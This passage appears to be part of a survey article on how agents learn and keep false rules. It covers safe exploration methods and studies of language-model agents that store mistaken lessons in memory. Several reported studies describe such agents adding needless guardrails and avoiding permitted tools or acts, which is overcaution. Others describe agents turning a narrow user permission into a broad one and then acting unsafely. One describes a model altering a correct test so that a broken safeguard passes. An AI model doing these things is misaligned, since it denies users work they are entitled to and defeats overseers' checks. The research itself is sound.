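The prompted model received the same decoded feedback, but TRACE used no language model in this task. It used hand-written patterns to interpret the simulator's standard phrases and a filter to search the movie catalog. The gap therefore partly reflects the difference between a dependable search program and a small model. The version of TRACE that doesn't use named constraints had a success rate of 51%, which fell to at most 12% when Qwen3-4B judged whether feedback contradicted a constraint.

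A better test of the central idea leaves the decoder unchanged and removes only the testing step. In this comparison, TRACE with its default settings satisfied 90% of users, while the best variant that adopted constraints immediately, without testing them, satisfied 23%. The researchers also replaced some decoded constraints with false ones of the same type, such as a wrong decade.

| Share of named constraints replaced | TRACE | Immediate adoption, best variant |
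|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 23% |
| 20% | 74% | 16% |
| 50% | 60% | 8% |

The false names affected only the proposals. The component that detected contradictions still read the original feedback, so these results don't show what would happen if the same misreading corrupted both. Satisfying the user also did not require learning all the rules. Even without false names, TRACE adopted every true constraint in only 59% of runs.

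Testing also uses up chances to act. With one round per candidate, TRACE satisfied 65% of users after an average of 4.4 rounds of feedback. With a limit of 20 lists, it satisfied 78% when it used three rounds per candidate and 73% when it used five.

#### What happens after adoption

TRACE has no step for removing a constraint it has adopted. Later tests can produce evidence against an adopted constraint, because each test tries actions that satisfy all the adopted constraints as well as the new candidate. But when feedback contradicts any of these, the algorithm always rejects the new candidate. For example, if it has wrongly adopted "1980s" and is testing "comedy", the reply "I wanted something from the 90s" makes it discard "comedy" and keep "1980s".

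Li and colleagues also let the algorithm start with constraints that it assumes are true and never tests, such as ones it verified in an earlier session. When they supplied up to two such constraints, all correct by design, success under the limit of 20 lists rose from 73% to 90%, and the average number of feedback rounds fell from 18.6 to 10.1. If a supplied constraint had lapsed since the earlier session, the algorithm would have kept enforcing it and attributed each resulting complaint to whichever candidate it was testing.

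## Learning the boundary without crossing it

When the alarm agents retested their acts, they committed about two violations for every three permitted acts they recovered. That rate is too high if a violation can injure a patient or wreck a machine. An agent facing such risks can move outward in small steps from an act it knows is safe, learn from someone who already knows the boundary, or let an adviser make its risky choices.

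### Small steps from a safe act

Suppose an operator may run a machine only at speed settings that keep its vibration within a limit. The safety margin is how far the vibration is below the limit, so a setting is permitted if its margin is zero or more. At setting 1, the operator measures a margin of 2. She knows that the margin changes by at most $L=1$ per unit of the dial. The margin can drop by no more than 2 between settings 1 and 3, so every setting up to 3 must be permitted. In general, if she measures a margin of $m$ at one setting, every setting within $m/L$ of it must be permitted.

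She can now run the machine at 3, measure the margin there and repeat the calculation. Suppose the true margin falls by half a unit per dial setting, reaches zero at 5, stays negative until 9 and is positive above 9.

| Setting tried | Margin | Certifies settings up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.25 | 4.75 |

Each step covers half of the remaining distance to 5, and the operator never uses a forbidden speed.

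Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, developed this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt, which also handles noisy measurements. For every option, SafeOpt keeps a range of plausible safety values. It certifies an untried option $x'$ if some certified option $x$ satisfies

$$\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h,$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the lower end of the range at $x$, $d$ is the distance between the options and $h$ is the safety threshold. SafeOpt then looks at the certified options that might enlarge the certified set and those that might be the best, and tries whichever has the widest range.

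Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an unsafe option and ends up close to the best option it can safely reach. They tested it on movie recommendations and on electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. Measurement error makes the certified region smaller. If the operator can measure the margin only to within 0.1, she has to subtract 0.1 from each measurement, and her steps approach 4.8 instead of 5.

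Safely trying actions closer to a boundary requires something that worsens gradually before the violation, such as vibration or pain. Many rules, such as an unknown speed limit, have no such signal, so a learner can't measure how close it is to breaking them.

### The far side of a gap

Speeds above 9 are permitted too, but the operator will never certify them. At a distance $d$ from a forbidden setting, the margin must be less than $Ld$, because it can't rise faster than $L$ per unit. A measurement there therefore certifies only settings less than $d$ away, so no step can land on a forbidden setting or pass over one, however many measurements the operator takes. Since SafeOpt avoids everything it hasn't certified, the false prohibition on speeds above 9 is permanent.

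A second dial that controls damping might provide a way around. If strong damping kept the vibration within the limit at every speed, the operator could turn up the damping, increase the speed past 9 and turn the damping down again. A permitted region is unreachable only if no permitted path connects it to the starting point.

The same limit applies to the method that Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) propose in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* for vehicles, such as drones and racing cars, that don't yet have an accurate model of their own motion. The vehicle carries out only plans that are safe under every model still consistent with the data. It picks plans that would reach an informative state under at least one of these models, so it learns something whether or not it reaches that state. The paper proves that the vehicle learns enough in finite time,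 but only about safe policies connected to the ones it starts with.

An agent that moves around also needs a way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) simulated a rover near a crater that it could enter but not leave. The paper's method, which requires a safe way back from every step, explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area without entering the crater. A version without this requirement soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.

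*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can cross some gaps between safe policies because a robot's failure usually takes time to develop. The algorithm first learns from which positions and speeds the robot can still recover, and which backup policy to use in each case. It then tries policies that may be unsafe, and switches to a backup when the robot reaches the edge of the recoverable region. This lets it jump straight to a distant policy without trying the unsafe ones in between. Baumann and colleagues proved that under certain conditions it finds the best safe policy overall while avoiding failures with high probability, and they demonstrated it on a real pendulum. The method requires time to intervene, which an agent doesn't have when it sends a confidential file to the wrong person, because the violation is complete once the file has gone.

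### What if the bound is wrong?

The machine's true margin never changes by more than 0.5 per unit, so the operator's bound of 1 is valid. If she had assumed 0.25, she would have used the margin of 2 at setting 1 to certify every setting up to 9, including the whole forbidden range. If she had assumed 4 and the dial had only whole-number settings, she could not have moved up from 1.

According to *Transductive Active Learning* (2024), the bound is typically unknown, and a worst-case value is usually so large that it prevents expansion. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) notes that an agent can't simply estimate the bound by experiment, because the experiments would already have to be safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) adds that safety probably changes fastest in unsafe areas, which the agent will never visit. A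 single bound for all options can therefore be too strict, so the paper estimates smoothness separately for smaller regions.

The ranges of plausible safety values can be wrong too. SafeOpt gets them by multiplying a statistical measure of uncertainty by a factor. The factor from the original theory is often so large that the algorithm can't explore, so programmers have used fixed values such as 2, 3 or 4, which void the guarantee. Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one test function with a factor of 2, and 2,862 runs violated the safety limit. They propose one version that uses a smaller factor that is still valid, and another whose safety relies on the bound $L$ instead. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) says this family of methods has had real-world successes but can handle only a few parameters at a time.

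### Requesting informative demonstrations

Someone who already knows the boundary can show an agent what lies beyond a gap. But a demonstration reveals little about places the demonstrator had no reason to approach, so what the agent learns depends on which tasks it asks to see.

Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025), in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, present an algorithm, GP-ACL, that makes such requests and needs no examples of violations. It assumes that the demonstrator takes a route that no small permitted change would shorten. It then repeats these steps:

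1. Find the points where the demonstrated routes bend in a way that the known constraints don't explain. The unknown boundary must run through these points.
2. Fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and an uncertainty for every location, and draw several plausible boundaries from it.
3. On each of these boundaries, find the point where the model is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal so that the shortest permitted route between them will probably touch the boundary near that point.
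5. Request these demonstrations and add them to the data.

If $g$ is the unknown constraint function, $\hat g$ one plausible version of it and $D$ the data so far, the third step picks

$$\kappa^*=\arg\max_{\kappa}\ \mathrm{Var}[g(\kappa)\mid D]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \hat g(\kappa)=0.$$

Qiu and colleagues compared GP-ACL with a method that samples at random, and checked how many locations each classified correctly as safe or unsafe.

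| Simulated task | GP-ACL | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first constraint | 99.96% | 97.88% |
| Unicycle, second constraint | 100% | 99.12% |
| Unicycle, third constraint | 99.56% | 94.92% |
| Quadcopter | 99.19% | 94.23% |

Both methods classified most locations correctly, and in the unicycle tasks GP-ACL's advantage was greatest near the edges of the obstacles. For the quadcopter, GP-ACL misclassified about 220 of 27,000 locations, compared with about 1,560 for the other method. In the simulations, a program that knew the true constraint generated the demonstrations, so the results don't show how well GP-ACL works when demonstrators make mistakes.

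A request can lead the demonstrator into a forbidden place. These experiments allowed a start or goal if its probability of being safe under the model was at least 55%, or just 30% in one case. A person who knows the rule could refuse such a request, and the refusal would also be informative.

A learner can waste effort by requesting demonstrations wherever the demonstrator's next move is hardest to predict. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on learning a demonstrator's goals, points out that some uncertainty remains even where the learner already has plenty of data. For example, a cyclist with two equally good routes to work may choose between them at random. Watching her for another year won't make tomorrow's choice predictable or reveal anything new about the rules.

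When the goal is to learn rewards, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the learner can reduce one part of its error by choosing settings according to how much it can still learn from them. Another part stays the same no matter how long the learner watches the expert in the available settings, and only different settings can reduce it.

### Exploring with an expert's answers

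In *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Li and Liu, 2024), the learner does the exploring. It sees what an expert would do in every state it visits, and it observes the results of its own actions. As in other inverse constraint learning, the learner treats any higher-reward action that the expert passes up as forbidden.

For each action in each state, the learner calculates an upper limit on its error about the constraint. This limit shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of visits. The first of two algorithms, BEAR, treats the limit as a reward, so it plans routes to where the learner may be most wrong. The second, PCSE, does the same but considers only routes that could plausibly be the best, since errors elsewhere matter less. Yue and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed grows at most in proportion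 to the number of state-action pairs, and that halving the permitted error takes about four times as many samples.

PCSE needed fewer samples to learn than the five other exploration strategies tested in four small grid worlds. In two of the grid worlds, the inferred constraints never fully matched the true ones, because some forbidden cells had no effect on the expert's behavior.

Unlike GP-ACL, these algorithms let the learner enter forbidden places. PCSE even allows routes whose estimated violations exceed the limit by a margin that shrinks as the learner's estimates improve. The algorithms are therefore better suited to simulators, or to settings where violations do little harm, than to factories or hospitals.

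### Handing over risky choices

An agent can save an expert's time by asking for help only when it can't tell whether an act is safe. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, Kosoy (2019) analyzes an agent that can either act or let an adviser act for it. The danger is traps, states that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. For example, one of two buttons might give a reward of 1 every time, while the other ends all rewards forever. No agent can test the buttons itself without risking the trap. But if it lets an adviser who never enters traps press a button once, it learns which one is safe.

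Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each of which describes both the environment and how the adviser would behave in it. The agent then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis by Thompson sampling and plans the best policy for it.
2. Before each act, it checks whether the adviser might take that act under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the agent acts. Otherwise it delegates, and sees what the adviser does and what happens.
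3. It updates the probabilities and deletes any hypothesis that has fallen below a threshold $\eta$.

The guarantee holds only if the true hypothesis is on the list and there are finitely many states and actions. The adviser must also never enter a trap and must take the best long-run action with probability greater than some $\varepsilon > 0$. With a discount factor $\rho$, the agent's average loss per round then shrinks at least as fast as $(1-\rho)^{1/4}$. With high probability, the number of delegations grows no faster than $(1-\rho)^{-1/4}$. If the agent's horizon, $1/(1-\rho)$, becomes 16 times as long, the bound on delegations doubles and the bound on average loss halves.

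These limits are loose because they also depend on $N^{1.5}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses. If the theorem's unspecified constant is 1, then with ten hypotheses, four actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the limit on the average loss drops below 1, the maximum possible loss, only when the horizon exceeds about 32 million rounds. The algorithm may do much better in practice, but Kosoy reports no experiments.

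### Confident mistakes prompt no questions

Kosoy's agent asks only when it is unsure, so it may never ask about a false belief it holds confidently. Suppose it has two hypotheses, that the park is open to bicycles and that it is closed. The road is safe either way, so whenever the agent draws "closed", it takes the road without asking. It asks only when it draws "open", because it then wants to ride through the park and can't rule out that this is forbidden. If it thinks there is a 1% chance that the park is open, it asks in about one interval in a hundred. Once that probability drops below $\eta$, the agent deletes the "open" hypothesis and never asks again.

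Without such deletions, any remote possibility of danger would make the agent delegate. Kosoy shows that the probability of ever deleting the true hypothesis is at most $\eta(N-1)$, which is 0.9% for ten hypotheses and $\eta=0.001$. But this bound assumes that the agent starts with equal belief in every hypothesis, so it doesn't protect an agent that begins with a dogmatic prior or inherits a false rule as settled fact.

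Agents that weigh the value of an answer against the penalty for asking have the same problem. Suppose an agent currently abstains from an act that is in fact permitted and would gain it 1 on each of ten future occasions. If the agent thinks there is a 32% chance that the act is banned, the expected value of an answer is 6.8. If it thinks the chance is 99.9%, the expected value is only 0.01, so it won't ask if the penalty for asking is 0.05.

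If an agent is justified in being 99.9% confident that certain acts are forbidden, it is right not to ask about them, because it would need a thousand questions on average to find one permitted act. But if a fifth of these beliefs are false, one question in five finds a permitted act on average, so each question is worth 200 times what the agent expects.

### Questions on a schedule

An agent can avoid this problem by asking about some of its beliefs no matter how sure it is. Suppose it has 200 beliefs about what is forbidden and asks about one every day. If it picks at random, there is a 37% chance that it won't have asked about a particular false belief after 200 days. If it goes through the list in order, it will have asked about all of them by then.

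An agent can measure how far to trust its own confidence by asking about a random sample of its beliefs. If it asks about 50 randomly chosen beliefs that it holds with 99.9% confidence and ten turn out to be false, the share of false beliefs among all those it holds with that confidence is probably between 11% and 33%. The agent then has reason to question the rest of them. Asking can also reveal that an action the agent believes is permitted is actually forbidden, without the agent violating the rule again.

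One answer may not be enough to overturn a confident belief. Suppose an adviser answers wrongly 2% of the time, and the agent is 99.9% sure of a ban. If the adviser says the act is permitted, the agent's probability of a ban falls only to 95%. A second independent adviser who agrees lowers it to 29%, and a third to below 1%. But if all three heard the same rumor, the second and third answers add little.

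Advisers can also be too cautious. Someone who risks blame for a wrong "yes" but not for a wrong "no" has a reason to forbid anything doubtful. Kosoy requires the adviser to take the best action sometimes, which excludes advisers who always avoid it. For example, an adviser who wrongly believes the park is closed would never ride there, and the agent would learn the same mistake. A schedule also doesn't help with acts the agent has left off its list because it never considered them.

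### Simulators as advisers

A simulator can answer many questions without a real violation. Baumann and colleagues note that it can often supply the safe starting point that SafeOpt and GoSafe need. Kosoy warns that training in a simulator is unreliable if the simulator doesn't reproduce all the relevant details of the physical world. If it gets one wrong, rerunning it won't reveal the error, because every run relies on the same wrong assumption.

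When people make the rules, a simulator can only return what its programmers put into it. If a programmer thought the park was closed to cyclists, the simulated warden fines them, so a ride through the simulated park reveals only what the programmer believed about the town's rule. A simulator without penalties could teach an agent that forbidden acts are permitted.

A simulator of the vibrating machine is more useful, because its predictions come from physics, not from anyone's opinion of which speeds are safe. It might show that the machine runs smoothly above 9, which the operator could never find out by small steps. But if its designers had checked it only against measurements from real machines whose operators had also stopped short of 5, nobody would know whether its predictions for higher speeds were right.

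## How language-model agents write false rules for themselves

A language-model agent can pick up new rules without any change to the model. After a run, the model reads the record of what happened and stores in the agent's memory what the agent should do differently. If the model misreads one run, the agent may act on the mistake in every later one.

The stored rule can be a lesson or a guardrail. A lesson is advice that the model may disregard, such as "use the other backup tool first". A guardrail is code that checks each action and blocks some of them, regardless of the model's reasoning. It is part of the harness, the software around the model that also includes its prompts and input filters. In some recent systems, a language model also edits the harness. It reads records of failed runs and proposes changes, and the system keeps the ones that reduce failures.

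### A guardrail for a rule that doesn't exist

In *Phantom Guardrails*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model with this job will leave a harness alone when nothing is wrong. They built a simple game on a four-by-four board and labeled every move legal or illegal. A model then read the records of twelve games and chose from four guards. One repairs garbled moves, one only annotates the board, one blocks moves off the board, and the last blocks "a special-rule violation". The code behind the last guard blocks only illegal castling, a chess move that never occurs in this game unless the researchers insert it by hand.

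Each of five models made 12 choices for every type of record. When the researchers inserted illegal castling moves, the models switched on the last guard in all 60 runs. When every move was legal and no game repeated a square, they never switched it on. When a few of the legal games happened to repeat a square, they switched it on in 15 of 60 runs. One model explained that the repeats violated "the special rule that a cell cannot be played twice". The game has no such rule, and the record labeled each of those moves legal.

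The error depended on three conditions, and removing any one of them eliminated it.

| What the model saw | Runs with the needless guard |
|---|---|
| Legal games with a repeated square | 15 of 60 |
| Legal games with a pattern that resembles no familiar rule | 0 of 180 |
| Repeated square, plus a note that the labels cover every rule | 0 of 60 |
| Repeated square, with instructions that don't presuppose failures | 0 of 60 |

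Many board games restrict repeated positions or occupied squares, so the models had a familiar rule to attach to a repeated square, but not to moves that stayed in one column, followed a diagonal or kept to the corners. Under the standard instructions, the models were also told that the records were "failing games" and asked for guards that would remove the failures. A model that took this literally had to find a failure somewhere, and nothing in the record ruled out an unwritten rule.

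One model, glm-5.1, made 11 of the 15 errors, in 12 runs. Two others made the remaining four, and two made none, so the three conditions mostly describe what triggers the error in glm-5.1. The evidence also comes mostly from board games. In a version about computer security, models at first seemed to add needless defenses in 59 of 60 runs, but some of the text meant to be harmless contained real attacks. After Wang and colleagues corrected this and another flaw, models added a defense in 12 of 60 runs with security-related words and 9 of 60 without them, a difference that chance could explain.

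### Why the score cannot detect the error

Systems of this kind usually score a harness by the share of runs that contain no failure with the guards in place. If every move was already legal, that share is 100% with any guards or none, so adding or removing a needless guard doesn't change the score.

The guard does no harm in this game because its code blocks only castling, but the rule that the models described would do harm. A guard that blocked repeated squares would stop legal moves, yet the score would still be perfect because it counts violations and not lost opportunities. Later games would contain no repeated squares, so their records could not show that the rule was false.

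Wang and colleagues also ran the proposals in a loop of four rounds, in which models could add guards but never remove them. The instructions no longer mentioned failing games, and each round displayed the current score, which was already perfect. Under a rule that accepts any change that doesn't lower the score, the needless guard was in place in 1 of 60 runs after the first round, then in 8, 10 and 11 after the next three. The request to keep adding guards seems to have had the same effect as the earlier suggestion that games were failing. One model that had never made the mistake when asked for a single proposal made it in 5 of 12 loops.

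A stricter rule, which accepts only changes that raise the score, rejects the needless guard if a model proposes it alone. But a model can propose several guards at once. In 2 of 60 runs on records with real failures, the rule accepted the needless guard along with two useful ones, because the useful ones raised the score from 8 clean games to 12.

The third rule required the model to cite, for each guard, a game containing a violation that the guard would remove, and a program checked the citation. The needless guard was never accepted, while both useful guards were accepted every time. In one refused proposal, glm-5.1 cited a game in which a square repeated.

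The judge in such a check must be given the true boundary between allowed and forbidden actions, which is easy for an invented game but not for an agent at work. The check also can't catch a false rule based on something that really happened. For example, an agent that got a "permission denied" message because of an expired password could cite that real error to support a false prohibition.

### When bad luck becomes a lesson

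*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested how models interpret real failures that mean very little. It used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two interchangeable tools. In a sample task, one tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the other in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's success rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, so it would still clearly be the right choice.

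Each of 11 models read a scripted run in which the better tool failed with a temporary error, and wrote a lesson from it. The instructions for writing the lesson came from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that has separate instructions for successes and failures. A fresh session of the same model then saw the full log, the result of the last run and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run. It picked the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% when it saw either an irrelevant note or a lesson written after a success instead.

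The lesson contained no facts that the log lacked. In one example, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that the agent should switch to the other backup tool when the first one fails. This is sensible advice during a failing run, but the next session applied it to the first choice of a new run and picked the worse tool. The lesson had this effect only together with the reported failure. When the session read the same lesson after a success, it chose the worse tool in 0.2% of cases. No session saw the failure simply repeated as a fact, so part of the effect may come from reading about it twice.

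Half of the logs included a statement that failures were independent one-off events. In those logs, the lesson raised the rate of worse choices by about 4 percentage points, compared with about 18 in the logs without it. Both figures subtract any effect the lesson had after a success. Without the statement, a recent failure might mean that the tool is currently broken, so switching isn't clearly a mistake. Most of the overall effect came from these ambiguous cases.

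Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. The first asked the model to judge the decision by what the agent knew before the outcome. The second used the same instructions for successes and failures, and invited the model to say so if nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of worse choices after a chance failure, for all 11 models and for the six with a clear effect.

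| Model | Standard lesson | Judge the decision | Same instructions for both outcomes | Irrelevant note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0% |
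| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0% |

Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after reading the standard lesson. Neither change clearly helped Mistral Large 4. Both changes could make a model slower to learn from a failure that signals a real problem, which the study could not test because none of its tools had really broken.

Lessons from lucky successes had almost no effect. After the worse tool happened to work, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. The lessons therefore made models avoid a good tool but hardly ever made them prefer a bad one, much as in the hot stove effect. The study stops after one choice, so it doesn't show whether the avoidance would last. An agent that switched would soon have reason to switch back, because the worse tool fails in 30% to 50% of runs. If the substitute worked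 almost as well, the agent would have much less reason to switch back.

### Wrong diagnoses

An agent can also misidentify the real cause of a failure. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examined old logs of Reflexion, an early design in which the model comments on each failed attempt and reads its comments before the next one. In these logs, GPT-3.5 Turbo attempted 134 household tasks in a text simulation and wrote at least one comment on 50 of them. For 16 of those 50 tasks, at least half of the later comments nearly repeated earlier ones.

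None of the 121 comments on those 16 tasks named the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cooled mug in a coffee machine, but all 14 of its comments were about a tomato and a microwave. The simulation restated the correct task at the start of every attempt.

When Dixit and colleagues erased the memory before each attempt, the agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try. Those two had taken seven and eight attempts with its false comments in memory. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, which the researchers attribute to limited ability, so the evidence that memory caused failures comes from two tasks. Their account of the original runs is also inconsistent, since they report that the 16 tasks took 7.6 attempts on average to solve with the false comments but elsewhere count none of them as solved.

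The suggested cause of these false rules is pass-or-fail feedback. Many explanations fit such feedback, and the model writes down one of them. In coding tasks, where tests identify the case that failed, comments got stuck in 17% of problems, compared with 32% to 82% in three kinds of task with pass-or-fail feedback. The tasks also differ in other ways, and the researchers used a different measure for one kind of task.

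To fix this, they had a program list the failed actions and show the list to the model before it wrote its comment. The share of comments that named the right object rose from 0% to 86%, and the agent solved three of the 16 tasks. The new prompt also restated the task, which may explain some of the improvement. A somewhat newer model, GPT-4o mini, named the right object every time without this help but solved only two tasks. Both models are several generations older than those in Nakayashiki's study.

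### How false permissions get into memory

The same process can produce a false permission. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline service agent that tries to pay for a changed reservation with a travel certificate, which the rules prohibit. The system rejects the payment. The agent decides that it performed the steps in the wrong order, and stores advice to reorder them and try again. It still treats the payment as allowed, even though the rejection signaled a violation.

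Zhu and colleagues define a self-confirmation trap as an error during a run that the agent's reflection then endorses and stores as guidance. Three annotators looked for such traps in lessons from retail customer service tasks that had at least one failed run. When the agent reflected on a single run of its own and stored the result directly, 22% of its lessons were traps.

The researchers tested cases in which an agent had retrieved one of these lessons for a new task. With the lesson in memory, the agent repeated the error in 50% of 60 runs. It still made the error in 30% of runs without the lesson, and in 20% with a corrected version.

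An agent can also record a real permission as broader than it was. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues had models do minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When a model asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me". The model finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In one note, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the user did not want to confirm actions such as deletions, and added "Just proceed."

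A judging model rated 93% of 599 such notes as broader than what the user had said. The researchers then loaded the notes into simulated tasks with much higher stakes, where acting without a check would do serious harm. Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of runs without notes. With notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%, depending on the set of tasks. The more recent Claude Fable 5 did so in about 5% of runs on the tasks where it should have asked the user first.

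Writing narrower notes might not be enough. In one comparison, notes that the judge rated as fairly narrow still led to unsafe actions in 79% of runs, compared with 86% for the broadest. Even a plain transcript of the original chore raised the rate for these two models to between 10% and 60%, so some of the overgeneralizing happens when the model reads its memory, not when it writes it.

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues had models repair ten outdated software tests, which is legitimate maintenance. The models then faced code with a broken safeguard and a correct test that exposed the fault. In 82% of runs with its notes from the repairs, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault, compared with 3% of runs without memory. The altered test passes, which removes the signal that would have exposed the false permission.

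### False beliefs that nobody arranged

None of these experiments shows how often agents in ordinary use acquire false rules. Wang and colleagues invented a game in which the right answer was to do nothing, Nakayashiki scripted the chance failures, Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to bring out harm, and Zhu and colleagues chose tasks in which something had already gone wrong. To estimate that rate, someone would have to collect the memory files of working agents and check each entry against the facts.

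Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, come closer, because they did not set out to produce errors. They left 13 Opus 4.7 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours, with blocks to stack, hills to climb and no assigned task. The program cleared each agent's context every hour but kept its memory files.

One agent wrongly recorded that its command for placing objects could not stack blocks reliably, and told itself to throw them instead. After the 30 hours, Cloos and colleagues gave the agent an hour to build the tallest tower it could, five times with its memory intact and five times with every mention of this belief erased. It built significantly taller towers without the belief. Another agent recorded as fact that a rock on the island could not be placed. It later tried again from a greater height, succeeded, and used the rock to reach the island's highest point.

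Like false beliefs about what is forbidden, these false beliefs about what is possible kept the agents from acting. The agents recorded different false beliefs, and some recorded none, so comparing their notes might have exposed some of the errors.

### Screening lessons before storing them

Zhu and colleagues' method, Execute-Distill-Verify, compares several attempts at a task before storing lessons in memory. Two different models each perform the task twice without seeing each other's work. A third model compares the four records and proposes one to three lessons. The first two models then vote separately on each lesson, and the system stores only those that both approve. Traps made up 5% of the lessons stored with this method, compared with 22% for direct reflection and 11% for a version of ReasoningBank in which one model performs each task four times and compares the results.

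The review rejects some correct lessons along with false ones. Of every 100 proposed lessons in the researchers' sample, 80 were correct and 20 were false. The two reviewers together approved about 66 of the correct lessons and 2 of the false ones, so the system lost about 14 correct lessons while keeping out about 18 false ones. If a lost lesson was a true prohibition, the agent may commit the violation again. The models also read and wrote 85% more text in total under this procedure than with direct reflection.

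Two votes help only if the reviewers make different mistakes. One reviewer approved 40% of the false lessons and the other 32%. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve about 13% (0.40 × 0.32), close to the actual 12%. Models with more similar training might share more errors. Zhu and colleagues don't report how many lessons the sample contained, so these percentages could be imprecise.

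The reviewers read existing records and don't rerun the task. They may expose a false prohibition if one of the four runs includes the act and it goes well. If both models avoid the act from the start, the records contain no evidence against the prohibition.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, propose testing each lesson before storing it. The agent first states when the lesson applies, what it changes and what result it should bring. It then performs a set of tasks with and without the lesson. Some are tasks where the lesson should help, some look similar but fall outside its scope, and some are tasks the agent could already do. The system stores the lesson if it brings at least a minimum gain on the first group and does little harm on the others. If the harm is confined to certain situations, the system narrows the lesson once and tests it again. Otherwise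 it rejects the lesson.

The TRACE algorithm tests a proposed rule only by obeying it, so a needless prohibition can pass if nobody objects. In the runs without the lesson, the agent can perform the supposedly forbidden act, and if it then does better, the comparison shows how much the prohibition hurts performance. Requiring a lesson to improve performance would also exclude Wang and colleagues' needless guard, provided the system tested that guard separately from any useful ones.

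Tang and colleagues report that 3.6% of the lessons their system stored were harmful. The method needs a safe place to try the act and an automatic check that detects a bad result. If the check measures only whether the agent completed its task, a lesson that recommends a forbidden shortcut can raise the score and be stored as a tested rule.

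## Why agents do not recheck the rules they have stored

An agent might get rid of a false rule in its memory by looking up where the rule came from, trying the forbidden act again, or deleting the note. It might also lose the rule when its software shortens the memory. Agents don't seem to delete much, though. Cloos and colleagues studied 13 agents that kept memory files for 30 hours on a simulated island, and found that the files grew steadily and the agents rarely removed anything they had written.

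### Two checks for six memories

Looking up a rule's source is the safest of these options, because the agent doesn't risk a violation. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests whether language models look up sources when they can't look up everything.

The model manages growth for a fictional software company and inherits six one-line memories, each linked to an archived record. According to one memory, a discount brought in 31% more new accounts but renewals fell, and the discount should not be used again. The model requests the records for up to two memories and gives a tentative plan. It then reads those records, learns that a competitor has cut its prices again, and chooses one of five actions, including a discount.

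In half of the runs, the ban on discounts was out of date. A later analysis had traced the fall in renewals to an error and approved discounts, but the memory still contained the old warning. A model that asked for the record behind the warning also received the later analysis, so one request was enough to show that the ban was out of date.

Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI asked for that record in 20% of runs, and in 23% when Nakayashiki repeated the experiment with new wording. Picking two memories at random would have included it 33% of the time. When the same memory reported the good results without a ban, the models checked it in 67% and 73% of runs.

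When the ban had lapsed, the models still obeyed it about three times in four, almost entirely because they hadn't read the record. In the first experiment, they read it in 32 of the 150 relevant runs and chose the discount every time. They chose the discount in only 2 of the 118 runs where they didn't read the record.

Nakayashiki then replaced one of the model's two requests with the record behind the ban. Correct decisions rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Across five experiments with these six models, three about discounts and two about choosing a supplier, the gain was between 61 and 81 percentage points. The lowest gain came from a supplier scenario with a contradictory deadline, and correcting one sentence raised that gain to 73 points. Ten other models gained 62 points on average. When the ban was still in force, the same replacement changed the six models' decisions by at most 2 points,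 so reading the record didn't simply make them more likely to ignore bans.

### Why the ban looked settled

None of the models that had read an outdated ban was planning to do what it prohibited when they chose what to check. They mostly checked the memories behind their own plans. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned to improve the messages inside the product and asked for the records on messaging and onboarding. It cited the warning about discounts as a reason to rule them out, but didn't ask for the record behind that warning. The experiments don't establish why models choose this way, but an earlier study by Nakayashiki found the same preference for memories that support the current plan.

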